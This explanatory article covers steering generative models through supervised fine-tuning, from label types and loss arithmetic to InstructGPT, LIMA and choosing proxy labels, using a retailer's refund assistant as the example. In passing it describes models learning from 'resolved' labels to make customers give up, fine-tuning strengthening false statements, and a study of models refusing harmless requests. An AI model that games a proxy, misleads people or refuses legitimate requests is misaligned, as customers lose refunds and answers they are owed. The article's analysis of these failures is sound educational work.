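# Steering a generative model with labelled examples: why it works and where it is weak

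## What labelled examples are and what they are used for

A labelled example is an input paired with the output, category or judgement that someone has marked as right for it, such as an email tagged "spam" or a customer's question with the reply a good clerk would send. Organisations use labelled examples to steer generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, towards results they have chosen. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further so that the outputs in the examples become more probable. AI developers use SFT to turn raw language models into assistants, and a company can use it again to fit an assistant to its own rules, formats and tone.

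### What a model does before anyone steers it

A generative model produces new text, images or sound resembling its training data. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the model is a very large network of connections whose strengths, called weights, are numbers, and that training software adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, rather than a programmer writing the rules.

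The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text from books, websites, code and forum threads. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a pretrained model, often called a base model.

Predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A model needs the method of long multiplication to predict the rest, just as it needs the rules of chess to predict the moves in many different games. So a pretrained model has learned grammar, facts, arithmetic and a good deal of common sense, none of it tied to a particular task.

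The model can use what it has learned only by continuing text. A series on post-training that Sharon Zhou wrote for O'Reilly describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might respond to the question "Why do people like golden retrievers?" by producing the same question about labradors, then about poodles, then a headline about adopting a dog. That would be a reasonable continuation on a web page of frequently asked questions about dogs. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

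Stronger models do this too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same words as a question, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and then stopped.

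The pretraining objective does not include what the user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish predicting the next token on a web page from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A good predictor does have to model people's goals, because the training text is full of people who have them. Marks and colleagues print a short story, partly written by a pretrained model, in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants, but those goals belong to the characters. The same model will continue a shop's chat transcript with a patient assistant or a rude one, whichever the preceding text makes more likely, and neither acts on the shop's behalf. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the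 models behind today's assistants have some agency besides that of the character they write, but even if they do, pretraining did not connect that agency to a retailer's refund policy.

### One message, four kinds of label

A hypothetical retailer sells household goods online and wants a refund assistant. Under its policy, customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery. Goods that develop a fault qualify for a full refund within 90 days, with or without the packaging. Staff decide cases where the facts are in doubt, such as a cracked screen that the customer may have dropped. The retailer wants the assistant to apply this policy correctly, explain its decisions politely, and pass doubtful cases to staff.

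A customer writes: "My kettle came five weeks ago and it has stopped heating. I no longer have the box. Can I get my money back?" The order record confirms the delivery date. Five weeks is too late for a change of mind but well in time for a fault, so the right decision is a refund. An experienced member of staff writes the response that the assistant should have given:

"I'm sorry your kettle has stopped working. Because the fault appeared within 90 days of delivery, you can have a full refund, and you don't need the box. We will email you a prepaid returns label today, and the money will go back to your card once the kettle reaches us."

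The message and this response together make one labelled example. The label here is a full response, but four kinds of label are common, and the retailer could attach any of them to the kettle message.

| Kind of label | The label for the kettle message | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The full response above | Which parts of the response matter and which are incidental |
| Category | "Refund", from a list of three: refund, refuse, pass to staff | How to explain the decision |
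| Comparison of two outputs | The response above is better than "Returns close after 30 days, so we cannot refund this order" | Whether the better response is good enough to send |
| Logged outcome | "Resolved": the customer did not write again within 14 days of the clerk's reply | Why the customer did not write again |

A demonstration carries the most information, since it contains the decision, the reason and the tone. It also takes the most work, because someone competent has to write it. Categories are much quicker to assign. They are the traditional kind of label, used to train spam filters, and a generative model can learn them as very short outputs. For example, it writes the single word "refund", and ordinary software acts on it.

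Comparisons suit qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can produce or score. In the second article of her series, Zhou notes that when people grade responses on a scale, one person's 2 is another's 5, but they agree far more often on which of two responses is better. A labeller can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several responses to the same message. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues used such rankings, along with demonstrations, to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Their 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (the input texts given to a model) and rankings for about 33,000.

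With logged outcomes, the retailer decides once, for every conversation in its records, that 14 days of silence counts as success, so nobody has to read the kettle conversation and judge whether it went well. These labels are nearly free and come from real customers. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists logged data among the sources of good examples, along with historical and expert data. Zhou is more wary of raw records. She advises heavy filtering and rewriting before training, because support logs contain errors and real conversations go off topic.

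### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Labelled examples are one of several ways to direct a model. Prompting, which takes the fewest resources, changes only the text that the model continues and not its weights. The retailer could paste its refund policy above each customer's message, perhaps with a few sample replies. Early prompts for pretrained models worked by making a good answer the most likely continuation, and they were fragile. Zhou's account for O'Reilly includes a prompt with two answered questions about dogs, followed by a third question and the letter "A:", to which GPT-3 gave a sensible answer. One extra space after the colon could make the model repeat "dogs" endlessly.

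SFT changes the model's weights by training it to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on the organisation's examples. After enough of them, a polite and correct refund reply becomes the likely continuation of a customer's message, even when the prompt contains no sample replies.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, the responses are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a program that checks the answer, a second model trained on human comparisons, or a general-purpose model acting as judge. The refund assistant, for example, might write eight replies to the kettle message, and those that grant the refund under the right rule would score high. Labels matter in RL too, because many of the scoring models are trained on human comparisons.

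According to Lambert, SFT pushes the model token by token towards one specific response, whereas RL from human feedback works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Zhou's rule of thumb is to choose between SFT and RL by whether it is easier to supply examples or a way to score responses. A company can show examples of its house style but would struggle to write a formula that scores it, so SFT fits. A mathematical answer is easy to check by machine but tedious to write out by hand, so RL has the advantage. Refund decisions fall between the two, because software can check the number of days since delivery but will have more trouble judging an apology.

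Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap, but much of it remained. However, the comparison dates from 2022, and it does not isolate the effect of demonstrations because InstructGPT had been through both SFT and RL. Companies now usually start from a model already trained to follow instructions rather than a raw pretrained one, and a written policy in the prompt is much more effective with such a model than it was with GPT-3. Fine-tuning is then useful for problems that the prompt fails to fix. OpenAI's guide recommends it for classification, nuanced translation, output in a fixed format and correcting failures to follow instructions, and suggests starting with 50 well-made examples.

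Fifty examples are very few compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but they can be enough because they mostly draw on abilities the model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the InstructGPT training as a way to "unlock" such abilities, and reported that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view, but only about light training that specialises a model. The largest developers now use so much computing power for RL that he no longer thinks the description fits their models. It does fit the refund assistant, which can already write English and count days. The examples teach it which of the many replies it could write is the one this retailer wants.

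OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not fine-tuned before, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs. A retailer that wants to train on its own examples will have to use another provider or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

### The outcome, the label and the behaviour

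The retailer wants the right customers to get their money back, the others to get a civil explanation, and staff to see the cases that need human review. This is the target outcome. Training uses labels as a stand-in for that outcome and produces a behaviour, which is whatever the model then does with messages from new customers. Steering can fail because the labels misrepresent the outcome or because the behaviour doesn't follow the pattern in the labels.

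Training on labelled examples fails when the label marks something other than the intended outcome. Suppose the retailer trains on conversations labelled "resolved", meaning 14 days of silence. The owner of the kettle goes quiet because the refund has arrived. Another customer goes quiet because a clerk wrongly refused her a refund and she has given up. Both conversations carry the same label, so a model that learned from them perfectly would learn, among other things, how to make people give up. Labels from careful people have a milder form of this problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with human values more broadly. They also found that labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. That is some reassurance, but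 OpenAI had recruited both groups through similar contracting firms, and neither group was the public that would use the model.

The other failure can occur even when every label is right. Suppose the retailer's examples include 200 faulty appliances, all less than 90 days old, because customers with older ones seldom wrote in. Both "refund faults within 90 days" and "refund every fault" fit those examples, and the retailer may find out which rule the model learned when someone writes in about a three-year-old toaster. Training can also change the model's answers on subjects that no label covered. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Their explanation is that training on a response makes the model more like the sort of character who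 would give it, and a person who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

The two failures need different fixes, and an ordinary test score can hide both. Suppose senior staff carefully work out the right decision in each of 100 refund cases. The existing labels turn out to be right in 95 cases, and the model's decisions match the labels in 90. If all ten mismatches occur where the label was right, the model has copied all five labelling mistakes and is right in only 85 cases. If five of the ten mismatches correct the mistaken labels, it is right in 95. Both models score 90 against the labels, so distinguishing them requires comparing their decisions with the senior staff's.

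## How training on labelled examples changes what a model writes

Supervised fine-tuning computes the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the labels, and then changes the weights slightly to lower that loss. Many of the method's strengths and several of its weaknesses follow from this procedure.

### The loss on a labelled response

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is heaviest where the model had all but ruled out what the labeller wrote. For a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, written in answer to a prompt x, the losses add up:

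L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The response to the kettle message begins "I'm sorry your". If the model gives those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 (treating each as one token), the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to about 3.2. This sum is the negative logarithm of 0.04, the product of the three probabilities, so lowering the summed loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole response.

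Each term assumes that the labelled tokens before it are already in place. Even if the model would have opened with "Unfortunately", training still measures the probability it gives to "sorry" after "I'm". This method is called teacher forcing. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that supplies much of the theory below, notes that teacher forcing differs from how people use the model afterwards. In use, the model continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

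The sum covers the response and usually leaves out the customer's message, although the model reads both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for this "masking" of the prompt: the assistant has to write responses, not customers' questions, and a loss on the prompt wastes training effort and may lead the model to memorise prompts.

The evidence for masking is weaker than its popularity suggests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on prompt tokens from 0 (full masking) to 1 (the same weight as the response). When the training responses were short, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and weights near 1 did better on long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) also reports that a low-to-moderate prompt weight worked best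 across five models and three training sets. In a smaller comparison, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained the same model twice on 30,000 synthetic examples, and the model averaged 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. These gains are modest, but a refund assistant that learns one-word categories has long inputs and very short outputs, so a small prompt weight is worth trying there. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also trains on the prompt, but leaves out the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

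### One training step, worked through

Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a score z for each candidate output. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Substituting this into the loss gives

loss = −z(label) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. The logarithm on the right contributes the predicted probability, pₖ, to the gradient for every score, and the term on the left contributes −1 for the labelled output only. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the labelled output and the predicted probability for every other output. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

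Suppose the retailer shortens its three categories to single words: approve, decline and escalate. A customer reports a cracked screen that may have been dropped, which under the policy is a case for staff, so the label is "escalate". The model gives approve 0.70, decline 0.20 and escalate 0.10. A step of size 1, taken directly on the scores, has this effect:

| Output | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
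|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.46 |
| Decline | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Escalate | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0.32 |

Each value in the last column is the old probability times the exponential of its score change, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.348, 0.164 and 0.246, and their sum is 0.757.

The probability of decline rises slightly, even though no label favoured it and its score fell. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, and the score of approve fell much further. Approve had held most of the probability, and some of what it lost went to decline. A second step on the same example raises escalate to 0.58 and lowers approve to 0.26, and this time decline falls too, to 0.16. The push on escalate weakens as the model approaches the label, from 0.90 in the first step to 0.68 in the second.

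Real training changes weights rather than scores, and in much smaller steps, but the same gradient drives it at every token of a response. A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Most tokens in a well-written response are this predictable, because the earlier words in a sentence leave little doubt about the next one. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured the loss token by token in models trained on long worked solutions and found that a small share of high-loss tokens supplied the main training signal. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 had a lower average loss than those written by gpt-oss-120b, largely because they contained more routine steps such as "3 + 2 = 5". A low average loss can therefore mean that the examples contain many easy tokens and that the model has barely learned the hard ones.

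Standard SFT gives every response token a weight of 1, so in the kettle response the word that grants the refund counts no more in the sum than a word in the apology. Several recent methods change the weights. Some of those that *PriFT* (2026) surveys emphasise tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, to avoid disruptive updates. One of them uses the token's probability as its weight. In the worked step, that would cut the push towards escalate from 0.90 to 0.09, which is a drawback if the retailer wants the model to learn to escalate. *InfoSFT* (2026) instead gives most weight to tokens of middling probability, and reports a better balance between learning new behaviour and keeping old abilities in maths, code and reasoning.

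### Matching the labels, mistakes and proportions included

Suppose the retailer's records contain 100 nearly identical messages about cracked screens. Clerks escalated 60 of them, approved 30 and declined 10. Under the policy, they should have escalated all 100 to staff.

Let qₖ be the share of labels that went to output k. The gradient on each score, averaged over the 100 examples, is pₖ − qₖ, because the −1 applies only to examples labelled k. The average loss is lowest when this gradient is zero for every output, which happens only when every pₖ equals qₖ. The best model by this measure therefore escalates with probability 0.60, approves with 0.30 and declines with 0.10. Its average loss is about 0.90. A model that follows the policy almost perfectly, giving escalate 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, has an average loss of 1.85. Continued training would move the second model towards the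 first.

The model copies the distribution of the labelled outputs, including the share that is wrong. This is often harmless. If half the clerks sign off with "Kind regards" and half with "Thanks", a model that does the same has learned the house style accurately. But the model also copies proportions that reflect how somebody assembled the examples. When a message gives too little information to settle the decision, the lowest-loss prediction is the share of each decision among similar messages in the training set. A retailer that fills its set with refusals will therefore get more refusals in doubtful cases.

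Optimising for the best output produces a different model. If escalate scores 1 and the other two labels score 0, the matching model averages 0.60. Moving probability from approve or decline to escalate raises that average until the model escalates every time. Reinforcement learning works towards this kind of maximum. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) lists as a known limit of SFT that cross-entropy raises the likelihood of the demonstrations regardless of their value for the task. The loss also ignores how much a mistake costs. A wrong approval on a £900 television counts the same as one on a £15 kettle if the model gave the right label the same probability in both cases.

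Software can close part of the gap by always taking the model's most probable category instead of drawing at random from the probabilities. In the cracked-screen case, it would choose "escalate" every time. This removes mistakes made in a minority of similar cases, but not mistakes that most of the clerks made.

Because training minimises an average, it can also leave the model performing badly on a few inputs. If the refund assistant has a loss of 0.05 on 98 messages and 3 on the remaining two, the average is only 0.11, yet the model assigns the right answer a probability of only about 5% on those two messages. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, point out that such inputs tend to be hard or rare in the training data. They trained small models with a limit on each example in addition to the average objective. Large violations of these limits became less common, and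 performance on the main task stayed mostly intact.

Exact matching is an idealisation because it assumes many labels for what is effectively the same input. Most customers' messages are unique, so a large enough model can drive the loss towards zero by giving each message its own label with near certainty. In practice, models both average over similar inputs and memorise individual labels, but at different times in training. Ren trained a small network on artificial data in which some inputs had labels that conflicted with those of similar inputs, their neighbours. The network's prediction for such an input first moved towards the neighbours' label, because their combined influence was stronger. Once the network had learned the neighbours and their influence had faded, it memorised the conflicting label. How long training runs therefore affects which of the two the model does.

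### How one example changes other answers

The neighbours could influence that prediction because the same weights produce the model's answer to every input. When training adjusts the weights for the cracked-screen message, it changes the scores for the kettle message as well. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. For a small step of size η on a training example (xᵤ, yᵤ), the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other input xₒ is approximately

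Δ log p(· | xₒ) ≈ −η · A(xₒ) · K(xₒ, xᵤ) · G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

G is the gradient from the worked step, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the label. For the cracked screen example, it is 0.70, 0.20 and −0.90.

K measures how much the scores for the two inputs depend on the same weights. For each input, one can calculate how much every score would change if a given weight changed slightly. K is the product of these results for the two inputs, summed over all the weights. It is large when the same weights affect both inputs' scores in the same way, and close to zero when those effects have little in common.

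A keeps the probabilities summing to 1 by subtracting the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each score change. In the worked step, the probability of "decline" rose because its score change of −0.20 was above the average of −0.44.

Suppose the model currently gives approve a probability of 0.90 on the kettle message and the other two outputs 0.05 each, and that three-tenths of every push carries over because the messages are similar. (K is really a table of numbers, one for each pair of outputs, but a single number keeps the arithmetic short.) The kettle scores then change by −0.21, −0.06 and +0.27, so the probability of approve falls to 0.87 and that of escalate rises to 0.08. One correct label about a cracked screen has made the assistant slightly more likely to pass a plain fault to staff. Examples of plain faults labelled "approve" push the other way, and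 the model's eventual behaviour depends on the balance between the two kinds of example.

Ren demonstrates the effect with handwritten digits. Training a network on a picture of a 4 made it more likely to call a picture of a 9 a "4", but made almost no difference to its answer for a 0. Ren observes that the network's measure of similarity usually agrees with human perception. But Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, found effects that a sensible person wouldn't want. They fine-tuned image classifiers and a language model on single examples and checked, for instance, whether the effects on other outputs weakened as the meaning grew more distant and stayed logically consistent. Both kinds of model violated these expectations, though suitable prompting partly fixed this. So a retailer can't safely predict from the meaning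 of two messages how much an example about one will change the answer to the other.

The formula is more complicated for full responses, because training on each token of the labelled response affects the probability of every token in every other possible response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the analysis by considering only the first token of the response. Ren and Sutherland consider the whole response and track a selection of alternatives during training. Their experiments, described in Ren's thesis, used language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples from each of two public collections of conversations. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of response for 500 prompts.

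The labelled response became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of it rose at first and then fell, while scrambled, ungrammatical text fell throughout. The decomposition explains all three curves. A rephrasing receives most of the same pushes as the labelled response, so its probability also rises early on. As the model assigns more probability to the label's exact wording, the gap G shrinks and the shared push weakens. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the rephrasings then start to become less likely. Scrambled text never gets much of the upward push. In the retailer's case, brief training would make many polite ways of granting the refund more likely, whereas prolonged training would favour the exact sentences its staff wrote.

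When the researchers paired a training prompt with a response that belonged to a different training prompt, the probability of the mismatched response kept rising. It rose more slowly than that of the correct response, but did not later fall. Similarly, the refund assistant might become more likely to tell a customer who has changed their mind that "you don't need the box", which is right only for faulty items. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this effect may explain why fine-tuning strengthens some kinds of false statement. Their results support the mechanism, but they measured log-probabilities in small models, and a response can become much more probable and still be too rare for anyone to see.

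### InstructGPT and LIMA

The same arithmetic explains why a small set of examples can redirect a model with billions of weights. Training only has to change the relative scores of outputs, and for most of what a company wants, the pretrained model already gives the right output a reasonable chance. Raising the probability of "escalate" from 0.10 to 0.90 requires increasing its score by about 4.4 relative to the others, while an output that started at one in a billion would need an increase of about 23 to reach 0.90. Examples also reinforce one another because they update the same weights. Fifty refund replies differ in their products and dates, so the updates that favour "kettle" or "toaster" partly cancel, while those that favour a short apology, a reason and a next step add up. Developers also usually train on each example several times, which strengthens the effect.

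InstructGPT was an early large-scale example in 2022. In its SFT stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on about 13,000 demonstrations, going through the full set 16 times. For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, this stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). Pretraining had taken 3,640, so SFT added just over 0.1%.

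Even before the RL stage, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to a well-prompted GPT-3. The paper's best-known result, that a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, comes from the RL version. A comparison between SFT models is more relevant here. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN, using about a million examples from each. Against the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, these models won only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time. The test favoured the smaller set because both took their prompts from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing, whereas the public collections leaned towards classification and short answers. A company can fairly exploit this advantage, however, since its model will also be judged on its own customers' requests.

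A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took the idea much further. A team from Meta and several universities fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no RL. They took 750 from existing sources, mainly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and wrote 200 themselves. The other 50 came from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. They trained the model on the full set as many as 15 times.

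Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged its response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate check of 50 responses, the researchers rated half excellent and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

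In follow-up experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the example responses for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied prompts beat uniform ones, but using up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement. Adding a few examples could still help if they supplied something missing. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in a test of ten conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and trained again, it failed on 1 of 46.

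These percentages include ties as well as wins for LIMA. The authors wrote most of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people writing test prompts had been in contact with those writing training prompts. They also found LIMA less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak response. The rival systems date from April 2023, so the scores are of little use for judging today's models. The lasting finding is that 1,000 examples changed the model's responses substantially.

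Both projects also found that the loss on examples held back from training is a poor guide to when to stop. Ouyang and colleagues saw this loss begin to rise after one pass through the training data, while labellers' ratings kept improving with more passes. Zhou and colleagues saw the same divergence and chose the final version of their model by reading its responses to 50 prompts. Ren and Sutherland's curves show that continued training eventually makes good wordings other than the trained ones less likely. This raises the held-out loss, which penalises any departure from one reference wording, but people reading a response don't mind if it differs from the reference.

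### Does fine-tuning teach, or bring out what is there?

Zhou and colleagues concluded from *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this strong claim the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

A good deal of evidence supports this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies in which SFT mainly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens and changed how confidently a model responded, without altering where it stored facts. The same review reports that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it make up more false information. InstructGPT's behaviour is also consistent with this. Over 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in other languages, although it often replied in English.

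The main objection is that LIMA's tests favoured the hypothesis. When raters compare answers to open-ended requests, they give a lot of credit for style, which is what fine-tuning supposedly supplies. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each, one on the LIMA set and the other on examples of the task being tested. The model trained on task examples did far better on school mathematics and on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Critics including Lambert argue that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training than the hypothesis would suggest, so training must do more than select a format.

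Part of the disagreement is over words, because neither "knowledge" nor "superficial" had a testable definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. If the shortest program that can use a pretrained model is only a tiny fraction as long as the shortest one that can't, the model already contained most of the information needed for the task. The program may include a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length.

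The measure is related to the loss because the researchers compress the training examples with the model itself before counting them, and a text's compressed size is roughly its cross-entropy loss in bits. An example therefore adds very little to the total if the model already assigns it a high probability, and a lot if it doesn't.

On a standard set of school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The shortest effective programs were mostly prompts, while those of middle length mostly trained the model on a subset of examples and the longest mostly stored weight changes.

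These results favour the hypothesis but also give its critics some support. Much longer programs hardly improved on 78.4%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that reaching the top of the scale may take considerably more information. A small amount of adaptation can therefore reveal a strong ability and still leave room for further training to improve it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also include the level of performance in their definition of "superficial", so the threshold depends on how good the retailer needs the assistant to be.

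Comparing models at different stages of training shows more clearly what each stage contributes. The best score the researchers could get from Olmo3 7B on the maths problems rose from 1.1% with random weights to 67.6% after pretraining. But reaching the best score from a pretrained model could take a very long program, about 6 gigabytes for the smaller SmolLM3. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to describe as a change of format. The measured lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Both models' post-training had also included training data for these same tests, which may account for part of the effect.

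How well skills learned through SFT carry over to new problems also depends on the demonstrations. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) observe that models fit their fine-tuning data extremely well but often struggle with unseen problems. They treat exact copying of the training solutions' steps as a sign of memorisation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* found that SFT with the standard loss generalised strongly when the prompts were varied and the demonstrations included the reasoning that led to the answer.

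For the refund assistant, the evidence supports using a small set of examples to teach tone, format and the choice between approve, decline and escalate, because a modern model can already produce all of these. Facts missing from its training, such as the warranty terms of a new product, are better placed in the prompt, where the retailer can also correct them without retraining. If the assistant has to weigh conflicting evidence about who cracked a screen, examples of that judgement, with the reasons written out, will help much more than a thousand well-styled replies on other subjects.

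## Turning a business goal into a labelling rule

Every labelled example applies a rule about which outputs are right. If the retailer doesn't write that rule down, its clerks' habits become the rule. Writing it takes five steps: state the outcome, choose something observable to stand for it, write the labelling guide, try the guide on hard cases, and revise it. A poor choice at the second step is the hardest to notice, because the model can then do well on every figure the retailer tracks without achieving the outcome.

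### Stating the outcome

"Reduce the cost of returns" and "keep customers happy" are reasonable business goals, but they are little use to a labeller. Suppose a customer returns a cracked screen and it is unclear whether the courier or the customer broke it. A labeller pursuing the first goal would refuse the refund and one pursuing the second would grant it, while the policy sends the case to staff. The retailer needs a statement that settles such cases. For example, it could say that each customer gets the decision the policy gives on the known facts, with the reason, and that staff see every case where the facts are in doubt.

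The retailer should also decide which mistakes are worst. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise starting from the decision that the model will inform. In one hospital's emergency department, that decision was who should get a quick first assessment. Missing an emergency does much more harm than assessing someone needlessly, so they asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, and judged the triage system mainly on those. Needless selections matter more in a care programme with few places, because each patient who doesn't need the help takes a place from one who does.

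The retailer would rather have its refund assistant pass a simple case to staff, which wastes a few minutes, than wrongly refuse a refund, which costs a customer money. The cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between these mistakes, so the retailer has to build this preference into the labels, for example with a rule that borderline cases go to staff.

An outcome is too vague if two experienced clerks can read it and each defend a different decision on the same ticket. It also helps to describe a conversation that would look good in the company's figures but still count as a failure. If nobody can think of one, the outcome is probably just one of those figures reworded. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI advises developers to set up evaluations before they invest in training, which makes them decide early what counts as success.

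### Choosing something observable

The retailer's database doesn't record whether a decision was right. It records dates, refund amounts, messages, ratings and ticket statuses, and any of these used as the label is a proxy for the outcome. The retailer has to check when the proxy and the outcome differ, and whether those cases are scattered or mostly involve one kind of customer or decision. The *Playbook* lists several such mismatches in health care. For instance, clinics want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but train on all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no way to get there.

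Customer service companies often treat a customer's silence as a sign that the problem was solved. According to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, the company charges for its support assistant, Fin, when a conversation is resolved. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or stops responding without asking for a human. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation, but the poster asks whether anyone tracks customers who return through a different channel.

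Another user checked the label by reading the tickets. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the user reports that 16 of 40 tickets were marked "resolved by Fin", but that Fin had not solved 9 of them. The complaint concerned tickets where a human agent had replied after Fin. One customer's count doesn't measure how well the product works overall, but any company can repeat the check in an afternoon.

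Suppose a retailer labels 1,000 past refund tickets, counting a ticket as closed if the customer sent no second message. Senior staff then work out which refund decisions were right.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 530 | 90 | 620 |
| Reopened | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

All 90 errors among the closed tickets are wrong refusals that customers gave up on. Fine-tuning on only the closed tickets would raise the share of correct decisions in the training data to 85%, from 73% in the full 1,000. But the model would still learn from the 90 wrong refusals, and the filter would discard 200 of the 730 correct decisions, or 27%.

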